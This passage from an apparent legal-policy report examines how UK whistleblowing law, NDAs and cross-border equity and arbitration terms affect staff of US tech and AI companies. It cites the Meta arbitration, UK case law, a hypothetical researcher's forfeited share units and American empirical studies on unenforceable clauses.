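In the arbitration, Meta claims $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, further damages, and any earnings from book sales that it attributes to the breaches. At $50,000 each, 16 breaches would cost her more than the $780,000 payout. Meta has also asked for $1,500 for each breach of the emergency order, its legal fees and whatever she earned from the events.

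Wynn-Williams sued on 25 June 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported on the case for the Associated Press in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*. In *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to set the order aside. They rely mostly on US law, arguing that the order violates the constitutional right to free speech, that a US statute lets people take sexual harassment disputes to court despite an arbitration clause, and that California public policy forbids such agreements. They also argue that she signed under duress.

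The court heard both sides in August, and the arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October. Neither appears to have published a ruling since. On 4 December Wilkins described her as still under the order and quoted an essay she had published in the *Guardian* a week earlier: "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself."

### Equity plans that anyone can read

The agreements staff sign when they leave usually become public only through a leak or a lawsuit. Equity plans are easier to find once a company sells shares to the public in the United States, because the company normally has to file the plan that covers its executives with the SEC.

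SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, filed its share plan as Exhibit 10.4 to its share-offering documents. The plan allows awards to employees, directors and consultants, including options to buy shares at a fixed price, rights to a payment if the share price rises, and units that turn into shares when they vest. In the UK, a self-employed consultant could hold a valuable award and still fall outside the definition of a worker.

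Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its offering documents, which gave it the option of selling shares to the public. Staff can look up a plan only in documents that a company has filed publicly, not in a confidential draft.

A plan is only a framework. The worker also accepts an award agreement, often by clicking a button on a website. The agreement may specify the governing law, require disputes to go to a particular court or arbitrator, and make the award depend on promises in other documents. International companies often add an appendix of terms for each country, so a UK section may change the American terms for a worker in London.

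### Which of these terms are known to bind people in the UK?

Only the Meta agreement is known to have affected someone in the UK. Wynn-Williams was living in the United States when she signed it, and Meta was sponsoring her application for citizenship. Her case shows that someone who signs an American agreement and later moves to Britain can still be served with legal papers there. Because she was not a UK employee when she signed, it does not show what Meta asks of staff in its London office.

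| Document | Who is on the other side | What the worker can lose | Known link to the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaving agreement, used until May 2024 | OpenAI, with a separate company handling the equity | Vested equity, though OpenAI says it never cancelled any and has promised not to | None specific; press reports describe former employees in general |
| OpenAI NDAs described to the SEC | OpenAI | Government payments for whistleblowing, according to the letter | None specific; the alleged terms concern US authorities |
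| Meta severance agreement, 2017 | Facebook, now Meta Platforms, a Delaware company | $50,000 per breach, on Meta's claim in a US arbitration | The worker signed while living in the US and now lives in London |
| Meta share units, 2017 | The same company | Unvested units, on dismissal | None when she lost them |
| SpaceX equity plan | SpaceX, the owner of xAI | Depends on the terms of each award | None specific; consultants can receive awards as well as employees |

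The emergency order refers to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts in one country enforce arbitration awards made in another. As Wynn-Williams points out, Meta would have to enforce any award against her abroad. A British court might refuse to enforce it, but she has already lost more than a year of interviews and paid speaking work without Meta having to ask a British court for enforcement.

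Unlike her, an employee in London may have an employment contract with a UK subsidiary and equity from the US parent. The equity could also be held by a holding company like OpenAI's, which neither employs the worker nor runs the business. Workers who want to know what they could lose by speaking out therefore need to read the joining papers, the equity plan, the award agreement and any leaving agreement, and check which company is party to each.

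## Do UK rules reach equity and secrecy terms agreed with a US parent company?

UK rules reach some of these terms. If a US company sues a London employee in America over a share award, an English court will usually order the company to stop, even if the employee agreed to have disputes heard in an American court. The whistleblowing rules in the 1996 Act also apply to a London job whatever law the contract names. But no reported decision appears to settle whether section 43J covers a promise made only to a parent company. A parent company can also cancel an award without suing, and the worker then has to find a court that can remedy the loss.

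### Is the parent "his employer"?

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers agreements "between a worker and his employer". If a US company hires someone in London directly, that company is the employer, and the section applies to its equity and secrecy terms as it would to a British company's. The section is harder to apply when a UK subsidiary employs the worker and the US parent grants the shares.

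James Petter, who ran the UK and Irish business of the data storage group EMC, worked under that kind of arrangement. A UK subsidiary, EMC Europe, employed him, and its Massachusetts parent, EMC Corporation, granted him share units. In *Petter v EMC Europe Ltd & Anor*, Mr Justice Cooke (2015) put their value at roughly £49,000 to £651,000 a year, and at 35% to 57% of Petter's total rewards in every year but one, though the parties disputed the figures.

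Even so, Cooke thought that on any ordinary meaning in English law Petter's employer was EMC Europe alone. The subsidiary paid his salary and directed his work. The parent's agreements neither required him to work for the parent nor entitled him to further awards. An English lawyer's blog post, *Courts clash on jurisdiction over employees* (2015), takes the same view and cites an earlier case holding that a share option was not a term of the employment contract. The wording of the 1996 Act also helps the parent, because section 43J does not use "associated employer", the phrase Parliament used where it wanted a rule to cover other companies in a group.

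A worker has several answers, and the best one depends on the documents. Petter's units were conditional on his keeping to a "Key Employee Agreement", which was printed in the subsidiary's staff handbook and included confidentiality duties. It defined "the Company" as EMC Corporation and its subsidiaries. Cooke found a good arguable case that the parent's terms had become part of Petter's contract of employment, with the parent as an additional party. If that is right, a secrecy term in the share agreement is also a term of an agreement with the employer. But Cooke was applying EU rules on which country's courts should hear a case, whereas section 43J is English law. He wrote that the parent could be an employer under the EU rules "although it would not be such as a matter of English law".

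The wider definition of "worker" for whistleblowing in section 43K, *Extension of meaning of “worker” etc. for Part IVA*, may be more useful. Its rule for agency staff treats whoever substantially sets their terms as an employer, and it applies whenever a third person has "introduced or supplied" someone to do work. A researcher employed by a London subsidiary could argue that it supplies them to the parent if they spend every day on the parent's models, answer to a manager in San Francisco and have their pay set there.

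The researcher can have more than one employer for whistleblowing purposes. In *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust*, Mrs Justice Simler considered the case of a woman employed by an agency who worked for an NHS trust. If both bodies substantially determined her terms, the trust was also her employer for these purposes. In *Keppel Seghers UK Ltd v Hinds*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that tribunals should read section 43K to protect whistleblowers where they properly can.

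The parent would reply that the subsidiary does not supply workers to it, but employs researchers for its own business and passes on the results. That reply would probably succeed on Petter's facts, because he worked entirely within EMC Europe. It is less convincing for a researcher whose team, manager and computers all belong to the parent, so the strength of the section 43K argument can vary between staff in the same office. No reported decision appears to apply section 43K to a parent's share plan.

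Instead of section 43J, the worker could rely on section 203, which bans contracting out of the 1996 Act and is not expressly limited to agreements with the employer. A term that takes away a worker's shares for making a protected disclosure looks like an attempt to limit the Act's protection. The parent's best response is that the Act protects whistleblowers only against their employer and certain people connected with the employer, so a promise to anyone else does not limit that protection. That argument is untested in this setting, but a tribunal could use section 203 if it wanted to stop groups from putting gagging clauses in agreements with the parent instead.

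Victims of crime in England and Wales do not need to make this effort. The current rule, *Disclosures by victims that cannot be precluded by agreement*, covers any agreement, whereas section 202A, on harassment and discrimination, will cover only agreements with the employer. A London employee who is assaulted by a colleague can therefore tell the police despite an NDA with the parent. If the colleague racially harasses the employee instead, section 202A may void the NDA with the UK company but not the one with the parent.

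### A clause that chooses American law

A choice of Californian or Delaware law in an employment contract does not remove whistleblowing rights. Under section 204 of the 1996 Act, it does not matter whether UK or foreign law governs a person's employment. The job must have a strong enough connection with Great Britain, but this is rarely in doubt for someone who lives and works in London. These points are settled, but it is less clear how section 204 applies to a separate share agreement, because the section refers to the law that governs the employment.

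Rome I, an EU regulation on which country's law governs a contract, partly fills the gap. The UK kept it as domestic law after Brexit. Article 8 lets an employer and employee choose a foreign law, but the employee keeps any protections that cannot be contracted out of under the law of the country where they usually work. Article 9 also lets a court apply certain rules of its own country, whatever law the parties chose, if that country regards the rules as crucial to its public interests.

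The leading English case on parents' incentive plans, which predates Rome I, involved Alexandre Duarte, a vice president in the European business of the toolmaker Black & Decker, based in Slough. In January 2007 the US parent required him to sign a letter to stay in its long-term bonus plan. In it, he promised not to work for a list of competitors for two years after leaving. The list covered about 500 companies, including subsidiaries and affiliates. The parent put the same terms to 156 staff, and all but one signed. The letter included a clause choosing Maryland law.

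In *Duarte v The Black and Decker Corporation & Anor*, Mr Justice Field (2007) held that the letter was a contract of employment for deciding which law applied, even though Duarte did not promise in it to do any work. Field did not believe that the drafters of the Rome Convention, the forerunner of Rome I, meant to let companies escape the treaty's protection for employees by "hiving off" part of the employment relationship into a side agreement.

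Field then said that the English rules on promises not to compete belong to the general law of contract, so they were not the kind of employee protection that automatically overrides a foreign law. He gave the provisions of the 1996 Act as an example of rules that do, which helps whistleblowers. Duarte still succeeded on the choice of law, because Field was prepared to refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce a restriction on an English job that English law would not allow.

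*Duarte* is good authority that a parent cannot avoid section 43J merely by choosing Maryland or California law in a share plan, but the section may not apply to the parent at all. A judge could decide that the plan counts as a contract of employment, apply English protections to it, and then find that section 43J protects the worker only against "his employer", not against the parent. This problem did not arise in *Duarte* because the English rule on restraint of trade applies to promises made to anyone. Public policy may again help the worker. A judge who would not enforce an excessive ban on taking a job in England might be at least as reluctant to enforce a ban on reporting a crime to an English regulator.

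Section 17, the rule for victims of crime, is outside the 1996 Act and has no equivalent of section 204. If an NDA chose Californian law, a victim would probably argue that section 17 is an overriding rule under Article 9. A court would have good reason to agree, since the section exists partly to let people go to the police, but the point is untested.

### When the parent sues in America

Share plans often require disputes to go to a court in the company's home state. UK courts largely disregard such clauses in employment disputes because of section 15C of the Civil Jurisdiction and Judgments Act 1982. The section took effect at the end of 2020 and applies throughout the UK.

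Under section 15C, an employee who usually works in the UK can sue the employer there, even if the employer is based abroad. The employer can sue a UK-domiciled employee only in the part of the UK where the employee is domiciled. Employees are domiciled in the UK if they live there and have a substantial connection with it, which the court presumes after three months' residence. An agreement can change these rules only if it gives the employee a wider choice of courts, or if the parties made it "after the dispute has arisen".

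The second exception could catch out an employee who is leaving. A clause that sends disputes to an American court has no force if a researcher accepted it on joining, by clicking through a share plan, but it might be valid if the researcher signed it in a leaving agreement during a dispute about the shares. An employee in that position should ask for the clause to be removed from the draft.

Section 15C does not bind a court in New York or Boston, so English judges enforce it with an anti-suit injunction, which orders the company to stop the foreign case. The Court of Appeal first did this for employees in 2007. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Samengo-Turner v J & H Marsh & McLennan (Services) Limited* (2007) describes London employees in an incentive scheme that let the group stop payments and demand money back. Their bonus agreements specified New York law and courts, and companies in the group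 sued there. Lord Justice Tuckey treated the bonus agreements as part of the employment contracts and the companies behind them as employers. He saw the choice as "an anti-suit injunction or nothing" and granted the injunction.

Petter's case tested that decision with shares instead of cash. He resigned in January 2015 to join a competitor. EMC's plan let it cancel awards for "Detrimental Activity", and it took back 8,721 vested shares and his unvested units. It then sued in Massachusetts, where a judge ruled in May that only the Massachusetts courts could hear the dispute. Cooke agreed that Petter could sue in England but refused to stop the American case. He was impressed by academic criticism of *Samengo-Turner*, especially the point that the employees had taken the benefits of an agreement and then asked a court to help them break it.

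The Court of Appeal overruled him on the injunction two months later. According to the law firm McDermott's *Ruling on UK Executive's Lawsuit Involving U.S.-Based Stock Option Plan*, the judges thought the dispute about the stock plan was "intrinsically bound up with his contract of employment". They felt bound to follow *Samengo-Turner*, though not all of them liked it. Lord Justice Vos worried that a company would have to give up its contractual rights or defy an English order. Lord Justice Sales answered that the rules exist to protect employees as the weaker party, and that courts should use the means available to make them work.

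After the appeal hearing but before the judgment, EMC asked the Massachusetts court to restrain Petter's English case and to decide the claim without a trial, according to Hart (2015) in *The effectiveness of a US exclusive jurisdiction clause*. The Court of Appeal further ordered EMC to withdraw the request for an early decision. A London employee in the same position may need lawyers in two countries to act within days.

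Both decisions depended on EU rules that no longer apply in the UK. In June 2023 the High Court had to decide whether the protection had survived Brexit. Robert Gagliardi, a US citizen who had lived in London since 2012, worked there for a Nevada investment adviser. His contract named the company's office in Crystal Bay, Nevada, as his place of employment but let him work elsewhere with approval, and nobody seems to have expected him to move to Nevada. He brought a claim in England for unpaid bonuses. On the evening a mediation failed, the company sued in New York to establish that it owed him nothing and to recover bonuses it had already paid.

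In *Gagliardi v Evolution Capital Management LLC* (2023), Mr Justice Foxton held that section 15C preserved the old protection and granted the injunction. The law firm BDBF's *Successfully obtaining the first post Brexit employment anti suit injunction* describes the injunction as the first of its kind under the section. Foxton did not go as far as ordering the company to discontinue the New York case, partly because it had said it was willing to challenge *Samengo-Turner* in a higher court. No higher court appears to have overturned *Samengo-Turner* since. The rule is therefore settled up to the Court of Appeal, but the Supreme Court could still change it.

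Evolution employed Gagliardi directly, so Foxton did not have to decide whether a parent can be an "employer" under section 15C. The two appeal decisions strongly suggest that it can. The position is less certain for an NDA with the parent that has no shares or bonus attached. The judges in the earlier cases emphasised that the awards rewarded the employees for their work, which an NDA does not do. A researcher could still argue that the parent asked for the NDA only because of the job.

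### Bringing the parent before a tribunal

Whistleblowing claims go to employment tribunals, which have their own rules. Sebastian Lapinski, a member of a London partnership, brought discrimination claims that named three individuals in Sweden. In *Peder Prähl & Ors v Sebastian Lapinski*, Judge Auerbach (2025) held that the tribunal could hear the claims against them and that Lapinski did not need permission to send the claim abroad. An appeal judgment a month earlier had reached the same conclusion. The law firm HSF Kramer summarises it as holding that if a British statute covers a claim, it also gives the tribunal power over respondents overseas, unless another rule of equal force displaces that power.

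Not every judge has agreed. *Stena Drilling PTE Limited v Tristan Smith* (2024) treats section 15C and a companion section as the only route to jurisdiction over employment contracts. In *TwistDX Ltd and Others v Dr N Armes and Others*, Judge Tayler (2024) allowed claims against people based in the US to continue because those people had not shown that the jurisdiction argument was hopeless. EAPIL's academic commentary *Prähl v Lapinski* (2025) criticises part of Auerbach's reasoning and suggests that the decision did not depend on it. The barristers' chambers 11KBW, in *The international jurisdiction of the Employment Tribunal post-Brexit*, expected the Court of Appeal to hear the case in December 2026.

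A worker who wins this argument has shown only that a UK tribunal can hear a claim against the parent. The law firm Orrick's *Monthly Highlights* (2025) notes that, after *Prähl*, "employer" has a broad meaning in section 15C. That does not mean the word has the same meaning in section 43J, or that the 1996 Act gives the worker a whistleblowing claim against the parent. Lapinski did not have that difficulty, because discrimination law allows claims against individuals as well as employers.

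### If the plan requires arbitration

An arbitration clause cannot keep a whistleblowing claim against the UK employer out of the tribunal. The main authority is *Clyde & Co LLP v Bates van Winkelhof* (2011). Krista Bates van Winkelhof, a member of the English law firm Clyde & Co, reported that the head of an associated firm in Tanzania had admitted paying bribes. After Clyde & Co expelled her, she brought claims of whistleblowing detriment and sex discrimination. The firm asked the High Court to pause her tribunal case because the members' agreement required mediation and then arbitration. The judge refused because of section 203 and a similar rule in discrimination law.

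That does not prevent the parent from starting its own arbitration in California. The EU regulation behind section 15C did not cover arbitration, and section 15C is about where courts can hear a case. An employee who asked an English judge to stop the arbitration could not simply rely on *Samengo-Turner*, and would have to argue that the clause was void or that the arbitration was oppressive. No reported decision appears to deal with a parent's arbitration over an employee's shares.

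In Rogerson's case, the Court of Appeal said that English courts would not enforce a foreign award based on a clause that section 43J makes void. This helps an employee whose savings and home are in London more than one whose main asset is shares recorded in the parent's own register, because the parent can act on the award without going to an English court.

### Cancelling shares without suing

EMC's plan gave the parent considerable power over senior staff. "Detrimental Activity" included breaking any company rule or policy, and any breach of the Key Employee Agreement, even by someone who had never signed it. That agreement contained the confidentiality duties, so an executive could have lost their shares by making a disclosure. For up to two years after shares were delivered, EMC could in some cases take them back or demand the gain the executive had made on them. It could also deduct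 the money from anything else it owed them. If EMC went to court and won, the executive had to pay its legal fees.

A committee in Massachusetts could take the main step by passing a resolution. EMC would not need to prove anything first, and an English judge would have no lawsuit to stop.

Losing shares because of a protected disclosure is plainly unfavourable treatment, but whether the worker has a claim depends on who was responsible. Section 47B covers acts by the employer, by a fellow worker in the course of employment, and by an agent acting with the employer's authority. The UK company is usually also liable for what the fellow worker or agent does.

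If a London manager tells the parent about a worker's report to a regulator and recommends cancelling the worker's award, the worker has a good claim against both the manager and the UK company. The same should be true if HR records the worker as dismissed for misconduct because of the report, knowing that this will trigger forfeiture. In Petter's case there was some evidence that subsidiaries helped decide who received units. Messages between the UK company and its parent may therefore be the most important documents in the claim.

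The worker has a harder case if the parent learns of the report from a newspaper and acts alone. An executive in San Francisco is not the worker's colleague at the UK company unless they also work there. A parent normally gives its subsidiary instructions, so it is hard to call the parent the subsidiary's agent. The worker would probably have to show that the parent was an employer under section 43K, whose wider definition also applies to detriment claims. If the UK company's offer letter promised equity as part of the pay, the worker could also ask the UK company to make up the loss. How a tribunal would treat a parent that acted alone is untested.

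A tribunal can award whatever compensation it considers just and equitable, with no upper limit, but it cannot order a parent to put shares back in an account. A High Court judge could declare that the cancellation had no effect. Cooke thought a Massachusetts court would not recognise such a ruling unless EMC had accepted the English court's authority. If EMC ignored the ruling, Petter would have had to bring a further claim in England for damages.

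Money is easier to collect. A British court can order payment from the UK company's bank account. In principle, a creditor with an unpaid judgment can also ask the court to charge the debt against the parent's shares in an English subsidiary, though a large company would probably pay before that happened. The worker would still receive cash in an amount set by a judge, which may be a poor substitute for shares that are rising quickly in price.

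### A researcher with £200,000 in vested units

Suppose a researcher works in London for the UK subsidiary of a Californian AI company. The researcher has earned 4,000 share units, worth £50 each and £200,000 in total, but the parent has not yet delivered the shares. In February 2027 the researcher resigns, and the parent writes to ask the researcher to sign a promise never to criticise the group. The parent will cancel the units unless the researcher signs within seven days.

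The researcher knows that the UK company trained a model on hospital records that it was legally required to delete. The Information Commissioner, who regulates the use of personal data, is a prescribed person for that subject. The researcher signs the letter, reports the matter to the Commissioner in March and includes only the evidence the regulator needs. In this example, the report is a protected disclosure. In April the parent cancels the units.

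| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does the promise forbid the report, if the UK company is also a party to the letter? | No. Section 43J voids it to that extent as between the researcher and the UK company. | Settled |
| What if only the parent is a party? | The researcher must show that the parent is an employer, or rely on section 203 or public policy. | Arguable |
| Does a choice of Californian law change this? | Not for the UK company. For the parent, *Duarte* helps the researcher. | Settled for the UK company; arguable for the parent |
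| Can the parent sue in California for breach of the promise? | An English court would usually stop it, unless the letter validly chose a Californian court after the dispute had arisen. | Settled up to the Court of Appeal; the exception is untested here |
| Can the parent start an arbitration in California? | Probably, though the researcher could resist enforcement in England. | Untested |
| Can the researcher claim £200,000 if a London manager prompted the cancellation because of the report? | Yes, from the manager and usually the UK company. | Settled, if the researcher can prove it |
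| What if the parent acted entirely alone? | Only if the parent counts as an employer, or the UK company had its own duty to provide the equity. | Untested |
| Can a British court get the units back? | It can declare the researcher's rights, but an American court may ignore the ruling. | Arguable |

The parent would probably argue that it cancelled the units because the researcher had criticised the group. That argument is unlikely to succeed if the report was the only criticism. The parent would have a stronger case if the researcher had also attacked the company's management online or taken thousands of unrelated files.

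The size of an award is uncertain too. If the shares rise to £65 before the hearing, the units would have been worth £260,000, and the tribunal would have to decide when the researcher could and would have sold them. If it found that the researcher had made the report in bad faith, it could reduce an award of £200,000 to as little as £150,000.

If the researcher refuses to sign, loses the units in February and goes to the regulator in March, the cancellation cannot have been a punishment for the report, because it came first. The researcher has a contract claim if the plan did not allow the parent to cancel earned units over a refusal to make a new promise. An English court should be able to hear that claim, although it would probably interpret the plan under Californian law. If the plan did allow cancellation, the researcher may have no claim at all.

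The result could be different if the researcher had emailed a manager about the hospital records in January. That email would itself have been a protected disclosure, and a tribunal could then ask whether it was the reason for the ultimatum. Someone who receives a letter like the parent company's should therefore consider reporting the wrongdoing internally before the deadline, in writing and with the facts.

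### What American law might add

California's SB 53, a law about the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars the developer itself from making or enforcing a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting specified dangers, so the question of whether a parent company is an employer under section 43K does not arise. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, who can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power over them or over the problem.

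The law covers a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers breaches of SB 53. The researcher's report about hospital records does not qualify, and the Information Commissioner is not a listed recipient. A colleague would have a better case if they told the Attorney General about test results showing that a model could help to spread a disease. Whether the law protects someone employed by a UK subsidiary is untested. American courts often assume that a state's employment laws do not apply to work done elsewhere unless the legislature has made that clear, and the developer would argue that the colleague works in London for another company.

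The federal trade secrets immunity dates from 2016. It protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a US federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. It could help if the parent sued in America over documents that the researcher had shown to a lawyer. It does not mention foreign regulators, so the report to the Information Commissioner probably falls outside it. It also covers only liability under trade secrets law, so a parent might sue for breach of contract instead.

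US securities rules forbid anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce an NDA. These rules would help the researcher if the company had also misled its investors about how it trained the model. A threat to cancel shares might well count as impeding a report, but the researcher would have to report the investor issue to the SEC as well as telling the British regulator about the records.

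The choice of Californian law may work in the researcher's favour. Article 8 of Rome I stops a foreign law from reducing an employee's protection, but not from adding to it. If Californian law makes the parent's promise void, an English judge applying that law should find it void too, without having to decide what "his employer" means.

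## Do void clauses still keep people silent, and would penalties help?

Void clauses still keep some people silent, because people obey clauses they believe are binding. Nobody knows how many stay silent, since people who obey a clause seldom reveal that they had something to report. The British evidence comes mainly from document reviews and personal accounts, and the best measurements are American. Together they make a reasonable case for penalising employers that use void clauses, although no study appears to have tested the effect of a penalty on its own.

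### What British workers were told

The fullest British review of real agreements is the National Audit Office's *Confidentiality clauses and special severance payments* (2013). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, asked for 72 agreements with public-sector workers and was able to review 50. All but one required the worker to keep the agreement's existence and terms secret, and 23 banned derogatory statements about the employer. The auditors concluded that none of the 50 could legally prevent whistleblowing, but only six, all in the health sector, had an exception clause making this clear to the worker.

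The auditors picked the agreements to cover a range of bodies and grades, so the proportions can't be generalised to the whole public sector or to private companies. Most of these payments settled complaints such as unfair dismissal, and many of the workers may have had no wrongdoing to report. The review is good evidence of what employers wrote in the agreements 13 years ago, but not of how many whistleblowers they silenced.

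The auditors also interviewed people who had signed or refused such agreements. They found these people through a campaign group and Public Concern at Work, the charity now called Protect, so the interviewees were people with a grievance. One had spent five years reporting financial mismanagement inside a council. The council then paid the worker £500 to promise not to publicise the "whistleblowing complaints", with an exception for reporting crimes to the police and other investigators. The exception did not mention protected disclosures about other matters, although the promise could not lawfully prevent those either. The worker felt gagged but signed, and went to the media two years later.

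Another, a consultant at an NHS primary care trust, had warned managers in 2006 that understaffing and poor records endangered patients. The trust offered the consultant £80,000 to leave, and later £120,000. Its draft agreement expressly allowed protected disclosures, but the consultant still expected to be gagged and refused to sign. The draft banned derogatory statements and required the return of all documents, and the trust also wanted a signed statement that it had dealt with every concern. Even with protected disclosures allowed, it is hard to report a problem after handing over the evidence and declaring the problem solved. The trust apologised in 2011 and reinstated the consultant.

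MPs who followed up the auditors' work said they had heard "shocking examples" of public bodies paying off people who raised concerns about patient or child safety, according to Public Finance's *Secret severance deals ‘cover up failure’, say MPs*.

Few people would have known enough to ignore a void clause. In a 2011 YouGov survey for Public Concern at Work, which the National Audit Office cites, 21% of respondents thought the law gave whistleblowers no protection and 56% did not know. Fewer than a quarter knew that whistleblowers had legal protection. The survey is old, and the question was about legal protection in general rather than NDAs.

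In 2023 the Legal Services Board asked for evidence about the misuse of NDAs and received 103 responses. Some people contacted the board but never sent their evidence because they were worried about what their NDA allowed, according to Gilsenan, Langtry and McCrone (2023), in *Professional Ethics*. This is direct evidence of silence, though the paper does not say how many people this affected or show whether the clauses were void. It also says the responses cannot show how common misuse is. Littleton Chambers' *Non-disclosure agreements*, a barrister's commentary, adds that people with bad experiences were more likely to reply.

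The Legal Services Board heard from 74 people with experience of NDAs. Much of the evidence concerned bullying, harassment and discrimination, though some people alleged fraud or tax evasion. One respondent to the board cited its own survey, in which 95% of people who had signed an NDA reported continuing mental health problems. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the NDA contributed to these problems and how much was due to the events that led to it.

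Moran tells a similar story about women whose Oxford college asked them to sign gagging orders after they reported sexual assaults. The orders were not legally binding, but the women believed they could not speak to friends, family, doctors or therapists.

These accounts are good evidence that people overestimate what an NDA forbids, but weaker evidence about someone who has found a safety problem at work. A victim of assault knows what happened and may badly need to talk about it, whereas a potential whistleblower may be unsure whether the evidence shows wrongdoing, and may stay silent for fear of losing their job even without an NDA.

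### Why people obey terms that do not bind them

American researchers have studied whether unenforceable clauses still affect behaviour by looking at noncompetes, which are promises not to work for a competitor. Some states refuse to enforce them, but employers there use them anyway. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used nationally representative data on 11,500 people. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state enforced the promise.

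The study found no sign that workers with noncompetes searched less or received fewer offers, but they were more likely to turn down offers from competitors. Even in states where noncompetes were unenforceable, workers often gave theirs as an important reason for declining, and those who believed their employer might sue were more likely to do so. People with and without noncompetes may differ in other ways, but the reasons workers gave make it harder to dismiss the result as coincidence.

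Few workers look closely at these terms. In *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force*, a related study, only 10% of employees had negotiated over their noncompete, and about a third first saw it after accepting the job.

Telling people that a clause is void may not stop it from influencing them. In an experiment reported in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told employees whether their noncompetes were enforceable. The information changed employees' beliefs and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable noncompete still influenced their decisions about a new job. This may be rational, because an employer can threaten or start a hopeless case that the worker still has to pay a lawyer to answer.

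Noncompetes are an imperfect guide to NDAs. A void NDA might deter people more than a void noncompete, because a worker who ignores a noncompete gets a better job, while a whistleblower takes a risk mainly for other people's benefit. It might also deter them less, because an employer can easily find out that someone has joined a competitor but may never learn who called a regulator.

### What workers wrote when the law changed

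*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied NDAs directly. Laws against using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois between January 2019 and January 2020, though New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. The study examined what happened to reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously.

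They compared these states with the rest of the country, and industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer. About 70% of workers in finance had an NDA, against 41% in construction. Some other statewide change should have lowered ratings in both industries, while the NDA laws should have lowered them further in finance.

The second pattern appeared in about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to 2021. In an industry with average NDA use, ratings fell by roughly 0.16 stars out of five, or nearly 5%. Workers wrote about 8% more about their employer's faults but no more about its strengths. Words connected with harassment or bullying appeared in about four more reviews per thousand, a rise of 22% on a low base. Workers who left poor ratings also became less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad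 non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary of the final version, gives slightly larger effects of 6% for ratings and 24% for mentions of harassment.

A complaint to a public body is closer to whistleblowing than an online review is, but the evidence on such complaints is less certain. Sockin and colleagues estimated that sexual harassment charges filed with the federal equality agency rose by 26%, although the rise among women could have been due to chance. They also estimated a 43% rise in workplace inspections prompted by safety complaints, but that too could have been due to chance, and the pandemic had given workers new reasons to complain.

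Other American research points the same way. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that press coverage of companies increased and became more negative after states weakened NDAs about misconduct. Articles on legal issues were an important part of the increase. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety and other conditions later improved.

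It is unclear how much of this would happen in Britain. The American laws let workers speak publicly about the conduct they covered, so the closest British comparison is section 202A on harassment and discrimination. Its effect may be slower, because California's law applied to old NDAs and section 202A will not. For other wrongdoing, Britain has had section 43J since 1999. Workers still have to work out whether a disclosure is protected, and telling them again that the clause is void does not help them do that.

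Sockin and colleagues attributed 20% to 30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, so a British reform that nobody hears about might do less. The three American laws also protected workers from retaliation, and California barred employers from requiring certain NDAs. The combined results therefore don't isolate the effect of voiding the clauses.

### The case for confidentiality

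Privacy is the strongest argument for NDAs. The UK government accepts that confidentiality can help a victim of harassment move on from a distressing experience. It can also protect an accused colleague who may be innocent, or a witness who may have given personal information in confidence.

Employers also have a legitimate interest in finality. An employer that pays £30,000 to settle a weak claim does not want the same allegations in a newspaper a month later, when no tribunal has ruled on them. If the settlement can't include confidentiality, the employer may offer less or decide to fight, which hurts workers with good claims who could not face giving evidence. Government departments told the National Audit Office that publicising settlements could encourage similar claims.

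The best test of this argument again comes from California, whose 2018 STAND Act banned secrecy about the facts of sexual assault, harassment and discrimination claims once filed with a court or public agency. Researchers analysed more than 250,000 Los Angeles court filings from before and after the change. According to Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), a brief from the centre whose directors worked on the study, filings fell modestly and slightly more cases lasted over 18 months, but litigation did not become more intense. Only one of nearly two dozen practitioners thought claimants had lost bargaining power, and then in about 10% of cases.

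These results weaken the prediction that settlements would collapse. The evidence on the amounts paid is weaker because it comes from lawyers' impressions. The Act also left employers free to buy silence before anyone filed a claim, which may partly explain why so little changed. British employers would still have reasons to settle without an NDA, such as saving legal costs and avoiding a public hearing.

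The STAND Act lets the parties keep the settlement amount secret, and the victim's identity too if the victim wishes. A Stanford Law School brief attributes the stability of settlements to these two exceptions. They address much of the argument for privacy and finality, though in a small office the facts alone may identify the victim. The brief strongly criticises states that allow an NDA whenever the complainant "prefers" one, because employers can pressure people into preferring it. The excepted agreements proposed for Britain would add independent advice and time to withdraw, but they would still rely on a stated preference.

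A worker's preference for confidentiality is a better reason for silence about harassment than about danger. A victim of harassment has a personal interest in who knows about it. A worker who has found a faulty brake or an unsafe AI model may also prefer confidentiality, but the people at risk have not agreed to it and receive none of the settlement money.

Trade secrets are a separate matter, since workers can usually report wrongdoing without giving a competitor the company's source code. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers from two finance firms. Removing noncompetes let workers move between the firms more freely, with no sign that more secrets leaked. Every contract kept its NDA, so the experiment doesn't support abolishing NDAs, but it does suggest that a company can drop one broad restriction on its workers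 without losing its secrets.

### Tell workers what the clause cannot do

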